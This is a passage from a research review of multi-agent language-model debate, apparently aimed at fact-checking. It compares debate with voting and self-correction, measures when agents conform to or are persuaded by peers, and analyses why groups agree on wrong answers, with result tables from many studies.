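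To improve this ability, Liu and colleagues train a model on pairs of its own solutions, which often disagree, and reward it for reaching the correct answer after reading both. The training also makes the model more accurate when it works alone, so the gain from discussion is the difference in accuracy between a debate and a vote among the same trained agents. The method needs answers that a program can check, as in mathematics, and real-world claims seldom have such answers.

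Hu and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite conclusion from Choi and colleagues. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hu and colleagues' theorem treats each message as evidence about an underlying truth, so one message can outweigh several others. If at least one agent starts with a response that fits the truth better than any alternative, the next round is more accurate than it would be without that response. Under some further conditions, the debate's final answer beats the initial vote.

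For the burglary claim, suppose E's quoted note, "only burglaries", is 16 times as likely to appear if the table leaves out other crimes as if it includes them. Suppose also that each of the three *supported* answers is 1.5 times as likely if the table includes all crime as if it doesn't. Starting from even odds, the four messages together favour E by 16 to 3.4 (1.5³), or nearly five to one. Under the belief-count model, E would lose three to one.

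That calculation treats the three *supported* answers as separate evidence, although all three come from one press release. It also assumes that agents give each message its proper weight, but in the example E started with the right answer and abandoned it.

Yoa and colleagues consider the two theorems compatible because they describe different conditions. They propose discussing only the questions where help seems likely to matter. In their system, a lead agent answers alone and consults another only if the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer suggest doubt. They report that this uses about 1.3 times the resources of a single agent.

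### Debate against self-correction

Bertalanič and Fortuna tested whether the other agents' messages add anything to a second and third attempt. Ten copies of a small model answered each question, revised their answers twice and then voted. The experiment had three conditions:

- In the debate, each agent read the other nine agents' answers, confidence scores and shortened reasoning.
- In self-correction, each agent saw only its own previous answer.
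- In the third condition, agents read reasoning about unrelated problems.

GSM-Hard contains school mathematics problems with unusually large numbers. MMLU-Hard contains multiple-choice questions on college mathematics, physics, logic, econometrics and accounting. The table gives the percentage correct and the average number of tokens per question.

| Test and model | One answer | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Self-correction | Tokens, debate | Tokens, self-correction |
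|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 | 18,240 | 5,396 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 | 23,816 | 10,707 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 | 17,809 | 5,335 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 | 17,401 | 6,170 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 28,631 | 12,831 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 | 18,723 | 7,009 |

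Self-correction did better than debate in every row of the table. Bertalanič and Fortuna report that debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens, mostly because the agents had to read each other's messages. Debate more than doubled Qwen's score on GSM-Hard compared with a single answer, but so did self-correction.

Some of the differences, including both of Llama's, are small enough to be chance. Except for Qwen on GSM-Hard, each row is based on 100 questions, which the models answered three times. In one of Qwen's three runs on MMLU-Hard, debate beat self-correction by 65 to 64. When Bertalanič and Fortuna made the agents' answers more random, debate scored 61.7 per cent on MMLU-Hard and self-correction scored 60.0. Debate brought no reliable gain in these tests, but the results don't show that it generally does harm.

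Ministral's result on GSM-Hard is much clearer. By the last round, agents that held a correct answer abandoned it 70 per cent of the time. Self-correction solved 100 cases that debate did not. In 56 of them, most of the agents had been right before the discussion began, so a vote at that point would have given the correct answer.

On the same test, at least one Ministral agent had the right answer after the debate in 53.0 per cent of cases, but the group chose it in only 20.7 per cent. This 32.3-point gap between oracle accuracy and group accuracy is the largest for any debate in the study. On MMLU-Hard, however, all three models had larger gaps under self-correction than under debate; Llama's were 41.7 and 24.3 points. A large gap therefore does not always mean that the discussion discarded knowledge, because more varied answers and lucky guesses also widen it.

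Bertalanič and Fortuna also report that up to 85.5 per cent of agents' answers matched the most common answer from the previous round, and call this sycophancy. The measure probably includes agents that already held that answer. When agents read about unrelated multiple-choice questions, the match rate was still about 25 per cent, as expected by chance with four options.

Having each Qwen agent read messages from two others instead of nine saved tokens but did not make debate better. Debate scored 59.7 per cent on GSM-Hard and 60.7 per cent on MMLU-Hard, still below self-correction. A single agent with room for a longer answer matched self-correction on MMLU-Hard, scoring 66.7 per cent with only 619 tokens. It scored 43.5 per cent on GSM-Hard, so a longer answer was not always as good as several attempts.

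These are small models, and Bertalanič and Fortuna tested only groups of ten with one set of revision instructions. In a preliminary run on GSM-Hard with the larger Qwen2.5-32B, debate scored 58.6 per cent and self-correction scored 63.0 per cent. They did not test models trained to reason at length before answering, a group that now includes the strongest models.

### When has debate done much better?

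*VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a large gain with a newer model and a more demanding procedure. The researchers collected 195 proposed answers to 58 competition mathematics problems. Each problem had one correct answer and two or three wrong ones, and the system had to accept or reject each answer separately. This task is closer to fact-checking than exam questions are, although the agents had no documents to assess.

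Five agents, all running on GPT-5.2, had different jobs. For example, one checked the algebra, another solved the problem independently, and a third tested extreme cases. In each of up to five rounds, every agent had to answer an opposing point and run a new check. Agents could judge the candidate supported, refuted or not yet settled, so doubt alone did not count as a refutation. The system accepted a candidate only if at least three agents judged it supported. The baseline was a single call to the same model.

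| Average of three runs | Single judge | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Precision: accepted answers that were correct (per cent) | 55.1 | 92.5 |
| Recall: correct answers that it accepted (per cent) | 52.3 | 63.8 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 137 | 24.7 | 3.0 |
| Correct answers rejected, out of 58 | 27.7 | 21.0 |
| Calls to the model per candidate | 1 | up to 25 |

A stricter rule for accepting answers can raise precision, but it would normally also reject more correct answers. Here the debate rejected fewer of them, so strictness alone doesn't explain the gain in precision.

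The extra calls might explain much of the gain. The single judge accepted about 18 per cent of the wrong candidates. If its errors were independent and equally likely on every candidate, a vote of five such judges would accept only about six wrong answers, and precision would reach about 84 per cent. Real errors tend to recur on the same candidates, so an actual vote would probably do worse. Cheng and colleagues did not run such a vote, and they attribute the gain to the whole system, including its larger budget.

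*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) compared discussion with other methods using equal numbers of tokens. Pairs of different models looked for errors in another model's answers on three tasks, one of which was checking claims against evidence. In the collaborative procedure, the models in each pair add missing evidence, acknowledge each other's correct points and look for weaknesses in their own case. A program checks that their quotations match the source, and a judge gives the verdict. This procedure did better than repeated answers from one model and better than voting.

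Averaged over six pairs of models, only the collaborative procedure beat the stronger model in each pair working alone. Debates in which the agents tried to agree did slightly worse than the stronger model, and debates in which they argued assigned sides lost 14 to 45 points on four of the six pairs. Chen and colleagues used a measure that penalises missed errors more than false alarms, so a group that flags errors more readily can score higher without judging better. The collaborative procedure's advantage may also come partly from the quotation check, which a single agent could use too.

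### What would an equal-effort comparison need?

To find out whether discussion itself helps, an experimenter has to keep everything else the same. Cheng and colleagues' experiment, for example, would need four versions with similar budgets:

- one judge answers 25 times, and a vote decides;
- the five specialised agents each answer five times without seeing any earlier work, and a vote decides;
- the same agents carry out a new check in each of five rounds, but read only their own earlier notes;
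- the agents hold the full debate.

If the second version beats the first, specialised instructions help. The third version adds repeated checking, and the fourth also lets agents read each other's messages, so only the comparison between the third and fourth measures the effect of reading those messages. The self-correction control in Hao and colleagues' exam study serves the same purpose.

Counting calls is a crude way to match effort, because later rounds of a debate contain much more text. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiment, one debate on a GSM-Hard problem used as many tokens as 88 single answers from Qwen. The ratio is different for money, since reading a token usually costs less than writing one, and for time, since independent answers can run in parallel but debate rounds can't. A study therefore has to choose the measure that matters to its users and report accuracy at several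 budgets.

A vote also uses a large budget poorly when the agents share errors. By Liu and colleagues' formula, 25 agents with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to about 1.6 independent agents, barely more than five such agents would be. Experiments should therefore also compare debate with a single agent that uses the same budget for longer reasoning or more searches.

For a fair comparison, all methods need the same information. If two debaters search separately, the single model should receive everything they found, and if they read a false message, the single model should read it too. The experimenter should choose the number of rounds and the threshold for accepting an answer on a separate set of claims. The methods can then be compared by how many false claims each accepts when all accept the same share of true ones. Repeated runs show how much the answers vary by chance, but three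 runs on 100 claims still test only 100 claims.

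## When a model changes its answer, is it persuaded or conforming?

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch showed that some people will give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line when everyone else in the room has given it. In 1955 Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two reasons for following a group. People may think that the others know better (*informational influence*), or they may want to fit in (*normative influence*). *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to language models.

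Persuasion and conformity are hard to tell apart from outside, as with agent D's switch in the burglary example. Models make this harder because they often change their answers when someone simply asks again.

### How many changes need no peers?

The exam-question study by Hao and colleagues separates these cases. Its five copies of GPT-4o at first disagreed on 1,048 of the 4,900 questions. Eight of those have no second-round data, which leaves 1,040 questions and 5,200 pairs of an agent and a question. Each agent then answered again in three separate conditions, starting from the same first answer each time:

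- it saw only its own previous answer (self-correction);
- it also saw the other four agents' answers;
- it saw their answers and their reasoning.

In self-correction, where agents saw no peer's answer, 1,923 of the 5,200 answers (37 per cent) changed. The other 3,277 were stable. When the agents that gave those stable answers saw their peers' answers without any reasoning, 960 of them (29.3 per cent) switched to a peer's answer. Another 487 did not switch when they saw only the answers, but did after reading the reasoning.

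| What preceded the change | Changes | Harmful | Beneficial | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No peers | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Peers' answers alone | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Peers' reasoning, after resisting their answers | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |

Agents changed 2,436 answers after seeing their peers' answers, but more than half of those agents had also changed their answers in the self-correction condition, where no peers were present. Without that condition, the study would have counted far more changes as conformity.

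The last row comes closest to persuasion, because those agents had ignored the same answers when shown them without an argument. It is also the only row where harmful changes outnumber beneficial ones, though by only 20. Persuasion was therefore no safer than conformity in this experiment.

The 29.3 per cent figure is imprecise because a single self-correction attempt is a rough test of stability. On a separate set of science questions, agents changed 16.7 per cent of their answers when asked to "reconsider", but only 8.8 per cent when asked to answer again. Rates also vary widely between models. On the main exam questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9 per cent of its answers under self-correction, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1 per cent. Qwen3-Plus changed only 47.8 per cent when it could see its peers' answers, which may have made its own answers more stable.

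### When does following the others help?

An agent can copy a correct answer only if a peer has one. Hao and colleagues tested how much this matters on 250 questions that an agent had answered wrongly and still got wrong after self-correction. They made up answers from four peers and varied how many were correct.

| Correct peers out of four | Agent's accuracy afterwards (per cent) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6 |
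| 1 | 14.0 |
| 2 | 61.2 |
| 3 | 89.2 |

One correct peer against three who shared a wrong answer added only 8.4 points, while a second correct peer added 47.2. The peers gave no reasons, so an agent could rely only on how many peers gave each answer and its own second look at the question.

Correct majorities were rare in the actual discussions. Of the 1,811 stable agents that began with a wrong answer, 49.2 per cent had no correct peer and 11.3 per cent faced a correct majority.

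The number of peers who share an agent's answer has a similar effect. Agents that were right but alone switched to a peer's wrong answer in 68.4 per cent of cases when they saw only the others' answers, and in 95.9 per cent when they also saw the reasoning (there were 98 such agents). Agent E in the burglary example is also right but alone. Agents that were right and had three peers agreeing with them switched only about 6 per cent of the time.

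Wrong agents were also more likely to change their answer when no other agent shared it. To compare wrong agents fairly with right ones, Hao and colleagues adjusted for the number of supporters and counted only wrong agents that had a correct peer. When agents saw only each other's answers, 33.1 per cent of those wrong agents switched to the correct answer, while 24.4 per cent of the right agents switched to a wrong one. The agents could therefore to some extent tell a good answer from a bad one, even without reading an argument.

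### Does the argument matter, or only its appearance?

If agents weigh arguments, an empty argument should change their answers less often than a specific one. Hao and colleagues gave each agent a correct "previous answer" and one peer who supported a fixed wrong answer. The peer just stated the answer, asserted that it was correct, added generic text such as "This option fits the overall context of the question", or gave a plausible but false argument about the question. The table shows how often the agent adopted the wrong answer.

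| What the peer wrote | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 64.4 | 20.0 | 23.4 |
| Assertion that it is correct | 64.8 | 23.8 | 37.8 |
| Generic text | 78.2 | 11.8 | 36.4 |
| Specific false argument | 87.0 | 37.2 | 54.4 |

The generic text made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the wrong answer and DeepSeek less likely, perhaps because the text contained no argument. The specific false argument worked best on all three models, so they do respond to content, even when it is false. That argument was also about 100 tokens longer than the generic text, which may account for some of its effect.

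These percentages are much higher than an ordinary debate would produce. The 500 cases came from questions on which GPT-4o had already shown signs of giving way. In about half the cases, the agent had not actually given the correct answer presented as its "previous answer".

### What if nobody holds the wrong answer?

In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) removed the peers. They asked six small open models questions from seven collections, then inserted six lines that stated the same wrong answer, such as "The answer is B", and asked again. They chose the wrong option to which the model had assigned the highest probability.

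When they were not attributed to anyone, these lines changed 66.5 per cent of the answers that had been correct. Attributing them to "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on lowered the figure to 57.4 per cent, while attributing them to a panel of expert professors raised it to 79.4 per cent. Asking the model to double-check changed 10.3 per cent of correct answers. When the lines gave the correct answer instead, the models corrected 63.1 per cent of their mistakes.

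Hu and Qu suggest that models treat a repeated answer as evidence, which would make most of the effect informational. A model could still take a statement with no speaker as something the user knows, and defer to the user. But the same lines changed 67.7 per cent of correct answers when they appeared inside a corrupted log file, which has little authority.

Repetition could have a larger effect than the number of speakers. In a smaller test with two models, six identical lines without a speaker changed 74.7 per cent of correct answers, while six differently named speakers changed 62.7 per cent. A fact-checking agent is in much the same situation when it reads one press release in several newspapers.

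Models also seem to be subject to normative influence, at least where no answer is correct. Bito and colleagues told models that they were at a meeting of 20 people who had to choose a banana or an apple to display in a room. Each model received a private preference for one fruit and heard colleagues favour the other. The two main conditions differed only in whether the ballot was secret or showed everyone how the model had voted. Four of the six models followed their colleagues more often in the open ballot.

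GPT-5.1 barely reacted to the open ballot alone, but it conformed much more when the prompt also said that the vote would count in its performance review. It isn't clear that a model wants acceptance in any sense, since it may just be predicting how an employee in that meeting would vote. The experiment also didn't test whether models would give up a fact for the same reason.

### Groups that get worse by talking

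The GPT-4o groups' final votes were about one percentage point more accurate than their first votes. Wynn and colleagues found larger changes, mostly for the worse, when they combined GPT-4o-mini with two weaker models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They had groups of three discuss 100 questions from each of three collections for two rounds, and repeated this five times. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each group's vote gained or lost through discussion.

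| Group | Common sense | Exam questions | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | −0.8 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Three Llama | −4.4 | −3.8 | −3.4 |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | −2.2 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | −8.0 | −8.2 | −6.8 |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Llama | −1.8 | +3.0 | +4.4 |
| One of each | −1.2 | +5.6 | +3.4 |

Accuracy fell in 21 of 30 comparisons across the ten groups. Having the more accurate model in the majority did not prevent this. On its own, Llama was far more accurate than Mistral, yet discussion with one Mistral lowered the accuracy of two Llamas by about seven or eight points. The losses with two copies of GPT-4o-mini and one Mistral were small enough to be due to chance.

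Wynn and colleagues then told the agents that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer and should maximise it. Harmful changes did not become significantly rarer, and in many groups they became more common. The idea came from findings that money had reduced partisan bias in people's answers to factual questions, but the models were only told about a reward in the prompt. The original prompt had already asked them to answer as accurately as possible.

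### How can both findings hold?

The two studies mostly agree where they overlap. Scores for three copies of GPT-4o-mini changed by less than a point on every collection, much like those for the five copies of GPT-4o. The large losses came from groups with weaker models.

Weaker models seem to be worse at leaving a wrong majority. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) had groups of agents solve logic puzzles in which some characters always lie. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents that began a round in a wrong majority ended it with the right answer 34.4 per cent of the time. For agents on the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the rate was as low as 3.6 per cent.

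Whether changing answers helps also depends on how often an agent is right when it disagrees with the others. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, the stable agents began with the correct answer in 45 per cent of cases. After seeing their peers' answers, they abandoned about 20 per cent of their correct answers and corrected about 19 per cent of their wrong ones. That is about 9 harmful changes and 11 beneficial ones per 100 agents. A strong agent among weak peers might be right in 75 of 100 disagreements. At the same two rates, it would make about 15 harmful changes and only 5 beneficial ones.

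This can't explain why three copies of Llama lost about four points, since none of them was stronger than the others. The belief-count model from the previous section predicts no average change for such a group. The second round, which the GPT-4o agents didn't have, may have contributed, because Wynn and colleagues found that agents which had kept a correct answer in the first round were more likely to give it up in the second. Some of Llama's losses might also have happened without any discussion. Wynn and colleagues didn't test agents reconsidering alone, and GPT-4o dropped more correct answers when it did so (452) than stable agents did after seeing their peers' answers (295).

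### Measuring how disagreements end

*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) looks only at questions where the agents initially disagree and at least one of them is right. Its *disagreement collapse rate* is the share of these questions on which the agents do not end up agreeing on the correct answer.

Suppose three agents start with ten such claims. By the last round, they all agree on the correct verdict for four, all agree on a wrong verdict for three, and are still divided on three. The collapse rate is (3 + 3)/10, or 60 per cent. If two of the three agents are right on two of the divided claims, a majority vote gets six of the ten right, so the group's error rate is only 40 per cent.

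The name is therefore a little misleading, because a disagreement that never collapses also counts. In the burglary example, the measure would have recorded the same failure if E had kept its answer to the end.

Collapse rates on common-sense questions were 80 to 86 per cent in debates between two agents and 43 to 52 per cent in debates among three. Each debate used Qwen3-32B, Llama 3.3 70B or both. Adding a judge to the two-agent debates roughly halved the rate. Part of that drop comes from how the rate is measured, because a judge always picks one answer and so leaves no disagreement.

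Yao and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini score each agent from 0 to 100 for echoing others without independent reasoning. The scores correlated at 0.90 with the rate at which agents abandoned correct answers. But the researchers had told GPT-5-mini to look for agents that changed their responses to match others, so the two measures partly count the same events.

### Mixing compliant and stubborn agents

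Yao and colleagues wrote instructions for eight temperaments, from a stubborn "troublemaker" to a "peacemaker" that values harmony above accuracy, and tested every combination in two-agent debates. Pairs of peacemakers generally did worst. The best pairs tended to combine an agent from each end of the scale, and the paper recommends this mix.

The evidence for that recommendation is thin. When two copies of Qwen debated common-sense questions, accuracy ranged from 81.98 to 83.87 per cent across 45 combinations, compared with 83.62 without special instructions. The best combination therefore answered only three more of the 1,221 questions correctly. When Qwen debated Llama, accuracy was highest with both models stubborn, at 82.06 per cent, compared with 81.00 without instructions. Choosing the best of 45 or 81 combinations on the same questions used to measure its accuracy will usually produce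 a small gain by luck. It is safer to conclude only that two very compliant agents should not be paired.

### Does it matter who speaks first?

In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) measured the first speaker's advantage among agents that answer in turn. Each group had one strong agent and two copies of a weaker model. The agents spoke in a fixed order for four rounds and then voted. The study covered ten pairs of models and 798 multiple-choice questions.

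| | Strong agent first | Strong agent last |
|---|---|---|
| Group accuracy (per cent) | 68.8 | 66.4 |
| Strong agent's influence (per cent) | 79.8 | 58.8 |

The strong model's influence is how often the group chose its answer over the weak model's, out of the questions where the two disagreed when answering alone and the group settled on one of their answers. When the strong model spoke first, its influence rose by 21 points, but accuracy rose by only 2.3.

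Some of this effect may come from facing a majority. A strong agent that speaks last in the first round has already read messages from two weak agents running the same model, the second written in response to the first. If the strong agent speaks first, both weak agents read its answer before giving their own. The disadvantage of speaking last shrank as the gap in ability grew.

Later answers can also have more influence than earlier ones. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment that found this when the agents' answers already existed and only their order in the prompt varied. An agent that speaks early shapes what the others write, but appearing late in a finished list may just make an answer more prominent.

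Instructions could partly make up for the strong agent speaking last. Telling it to be disagreeable raised its influence by 9.6 points and the group's accuracy by 1.6. Telling it to be agreeable lowered the group's accuracy by 5.1 points. When the strong agent was disagreeable, making the weak agents agreeable gave it still more influence but lowered accuracy from 68.1 to 67.2 per cent, so the weak agents' objections were sometimes useful. Having the strong agent speak first helped slightly more than any of these instructions. Both remedies require knowing in advance which agent is stronger on the claim.

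### Can anonymity reduce conformity?

Anonymity can mean hiding an agent's own vote or hiding who its peers are. The fruit experiment supports hiding the vote, but only for matters of preference. Hiding the peers' names does less to prevent switching. The GPT-4o agents knew their peers only by labels such as "Agent 1" and "Agent 2", and 29.3 per cent of the stable agents still switched. Hu and Qu's models had no peers and still changed most of their correct answers.

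Hiding credentials looks more useful. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that conformity to a majority with credentials stayed high whatever standing the experimenters gave the model itself. In Hu and Qu's experiment, removing the expert panel and leaving the bare lines cut harmful changes from 79.4 to 66.5 per cent, but it also cut beneficial changes from 78.4 to 63.1 per cent when the panel was right.

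### Why telling agents to think for themselves isn't enough

Hao and colleagues found the same trade-off when they told agents to change their answers only for a concrete reason, and never just because others disagreed. They first tried this on 294 agents that had started with a correct answer, had kept it under self-correction and seemed most likely to give in. The rate of harmful changes fell from 52.7 to 39.1 per cent. But discouraging change could hardly do any damage in this test, because all of the agents had started with the right answer.

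When a system is in use, the correct answers aren't available to it. The researchers therefore trained a program to predict which agents would switch, using only information available after the first round, such as how many peers share an agent's answer. Given one agent that would adopt a peer's answer and one that wouldn't, the program identified the one that would about 80 per cent of the time. A version trained to predict harmful switches was right only 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

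They then gave the instruction to only the 20% of agents most likely to switch. Harmful changes fell by 1.4 percentage points, beneficial changes by 2.1 and changes from one wrong answer to another by 5.5. Accuracy fell by 0.8 points, which could be due to chance. The instruction made agents change their answers less often, but didn't make them better at judging when to change. Hao and colleagues conclude that a remedy needs some way to check which answer is correct.

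The burglary example shows how hard it is to replace that with a simple rule. An instruction to stand firm would have protected E's correct verdict, but it would also have kept A, B and C on the verdict they based on the press release. A rule that agents can change their verdict only by citing a document they had not seen before would let A, B and C adopt E's verdict by citing the police table. It would also let D adopt the original verdict of A, B and C, because the press release is new to D.

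## Why do groups agree on a wrong answer?

A group can reach a wrong verdict in three ways. The agents may share an error before they exchange any messages, as A, B and C do in the burglary example because all three rely on one press release. They may start with different answers and converge on a wrong one, as happens when D and then E come to agree with A, B and C. Or an agent may still hold the correct answer at the end, but the vote or the final model picks another. Better evidence helps prevent shared errors, a different kind of discussion helps prevent convergence on a wrong answer, and a better selection method helps prevent a bad final choice.

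### When agents start with the same error

A vote corrects errors only if they are spread across different answers. Suppose four of ten agents are right. If the other six split evenly among three wrong answers, the correct answer wins by four votes to two. If all six choose the same wrong answer, that answer wins by six to four. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) therefore predicts how well a vote works from the models' average accuracy, the correlation between their errors, and how often wrong models give the same wrong answer.

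Models that get a question wrong often choose the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), they did so 87 per cent of the time on multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, although with 15 models answering, some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses.

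Mixing models from different companies may not help much. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), three leading models from different companies were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time when judging other models' answers, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more similar errors, so a vote among them may be less likely to catch the mistakes they still make.

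### Two catalogues of failure

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *M3MAD-Bench*, sampled 100 debates that had ended in a wrong answer and sorted them by hand into four categories:

- *Collective delusion* (65 per cent): agents reinforce each other's wrong assumptions.
- *Selection failure* (17 per cent): a correct answer appears in the debate, but the final step misses it.
- *Incorrect conformity*: a correct agent gives in to a wrong consensus.
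- *Context degradation*: the debate deteriorates through repetition or loss of format.

The last two categories make up the remaining 18 per cent. With 100 cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval for collective delusion runs from about 55 to 74 per cent. Li and colleagues don't report how many people sorted the cases or how often they agreed. Collective delusion includes both groups that shared an error from the start and groups that reached one through discussion, so the 65 per cent figure doesn't measure how much harm the discussion did.

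Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, built a much larger catalogue of failures. They ran 7,300 debates on tasks including medicine, finance, ethics and programming. Of these, 3,543 ended in a wrong answer, and 3,211 of those lasted more than one round. GPT-5.4-nano summarised each of these longer transcripts and tagged what had gone wrong, then sorted the tags into categories with help from GPT-4.1-mini. A transcript could receive several labels.

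Premature consensus appeared in 1,913 of the failed debates, or 59.6 per cent. The only more common label, at 62.1 per cent, was for agents keeping to a wrong interpretation after someone had offered a correction or an alternative. The table shows the four kinds of premature consensus, which overlap.

| Kind of premature consensus | What happened | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Social convergence | Agents treated agreement itself as evidence | 1,053 |
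| Anchoring | An early answer or a dominant agent set the course | 571 |
| Premature closure | Agents stopped although evidence was missing | 367 |
| Masked conflict | Agents seemed to agree but had not resolved a real dispute | 153 |

Three people annotated each of 200 failed debates to check the automatic labels. Their labels overlapped by 82 per cent for the six broad categories and 73 per cent for the finer ones (labels in common divided by all labels used). Against the annotators' final decisions, the automatic labels scored 0.91 out of 1 for the broad categories and 0.84 for the finer ones. But the annotators knew that the debates had failed, and the labelling model had this information too, which makes it easy to find a reason for the failure.

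A second test suggests that this mattered. Pitre and colleagues took 152 questions, each with one debate that had ended correctly and one that had ended wrongly, and had another model label the 304 debates without showing it the outcomes. It labelled 134 of them as showing premature consensus, and these were split almost evenly between debates that ended correctly and debates that ended wrongly. Two labelling runs agreed on 81.2 per cent of the debates (0.62 after correcting for chance). So although premature consensus is a risky way to reach an answer, it doesn't reliably indicate that the answer is wrong.

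### Did anyone start with the right answer?

Pitre and colleagues also tracked how the groups' answers changed, which distinguishes the causes more clearly than the labels do. The table covers the six collections that did not involve programming.

| Initial majority | Final answer | Share of debates (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 35.0 |
| Wrong | Right | 20.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 40.6 |
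| Right | Wrong | 3.6 |

About 92 per cent of the failures began with a wrong majority. In 13.5 per cent of all debates, or roughly three in ten failures, a minority agent started with the correct answer but the group ended up wrong. Subtracting these cases and those where the majority started out right leaves about 60 per cent of failures, in which no agent seems to have started with the correct answer. Those groups needed information or reasoning that none of their agents had.

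Access to evidence made the largest difference. On two collections of questions that require combining facts from several documents, retrieval cut the failure rate from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent. Neither giving agents explicit roles nor adding a supervisor had a detectable effect on failures. The final selection step also seems to cause fewer failures here than in *M3MAD-Bench*. The catalogue records a failed final selection in 219 debates, or 7 per cent, compared with Li and colleagues' 17 per cent. The two categories don't match exactly, and both studies mostly used small or older models.

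Models that start out disagreeing often end up agreeing on a wrong answer. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B discuss 4,158 ten-option exam questions over four rounds. The models gave their first answers without seeing each other's, and disagreed on 1,963 questions. On 469 of those (23.9 per cent), they ended up unanimously wrong. The rate was 12.1 per cent in mathematics and 34.8 per cent in law. In some of these cases, all three first answers may have been wrong, so the figure doesn't measure how often discussion led a model to abandon a correct answer.

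Of the 586 questions that ended in unanimous error, only 117 came from the 2,195 on which the agents had agreed from the start. The agents reached a wrong consensus on about 5 per cent of the questions they initially agreed on, and on about 24 per cent of those they initially disagreed on. Harder questions cause more disagreement, which probably explains much of the gap. Even so, initial disagreement is a useful warning that is lost if a system records only the final agreement.

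### Do more rounds or more agents help?

Pitre and colleagues similarly found that debates ending after one round reached the right answer 82.1 per cent of the time, compared with 46.4 per cent for longer debates. As with DebateCV, harder questions tended to get more rounds, so these figures don't show that the extra rounds caused the errors.

When Li and colleagues varied the number of rounds, accuracy levelled off or fluctuated, and on mathematics problems it fell slightly after the first few rounds. They also varied the number of agents, using 500 competition problems from MATH and 500 mathematical questions about images from MathVista. The table gives the percentage correct.

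| Number of agents | MATH | MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53.4 | 66.6 |
| 3 | 55.8 | 67.8 |
| 4 | 53.4 | 67.2 |
| 5 | 57.0 | 66.4 |
| 6 | 56.6 | 70.2 |

Li and colleagues conclude that adding agents generally helps, but the gains are uneven and small enough that chance could explain much of them. The gains also seem to come from voting rather than discussion. On the same problems, a vote among five separate answers scored 56.8 per cent on MATH and 67.0 per cent on MathVista, almost the same as five agents in discussion.

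In Pitre and colleagues' debates, going from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. A correct minority corrected a wrong majority in 7.9 per cent of debates among three agents but only 2.5 per cent among seven. The share of debates in which the group overrode a correct minority rose from 11.4 to 17.7 per cent, in part because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one agent that is right.

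### Why agreement is a poor reason to stop

Stopping a debate as soon as all agents agree saves computation and gives a clear answer. Wang and colleagues measured how often the agreed answer was correct when this rule ended a debate before the last round. Accuracy ranged from 94.9 per cent in mathematics to 67.9 per cent in law, where almost a third of the unanimous answers were wrong.

Groups of stronger models can also agree on wrong answers. Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, used GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as agents, with another copy of Claude scoring from 0 to 1 how closely their positions agreed. On exam questions, the score averaged 0.95 when the group was wrong and 0.93 when it was right. On school arithmetic, it averaged 0.38 when the group was wrong and 0.85 when it was right, so agreement did help to tell right answers from wrong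 ones there. The study used only 40 questions from each collection, and the groups were right at least 94 per cent of the time, so the averages for wrong answers must come from very few questions.

Morandi used the scores in a stopping rule called a sequential probability ratio test. After each round, the program calculates how much more likely the scores so far would be if the group were right than if it were wrong. It stops when the ratio reaches 19 to 1 in either direction, or after eight rounds. On arithmetic, it nearly always stopped after one round, using about 4 model calls per question, compared with 15 for a fixed five-round debate. On exam questions, the scores did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so 99.5 per cent of the debates ran to the limit. The rule did detect that agreement was uninformative, but it took 32 calls per debate to do so.

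Debating did not measurably improve accuracy. After five rounds, the three models scored 93.8 per cent on the exam questions and 99.0 per cent on arithmetic, compared with 94.4 and 99.0 per cent for a vote among their first answers.

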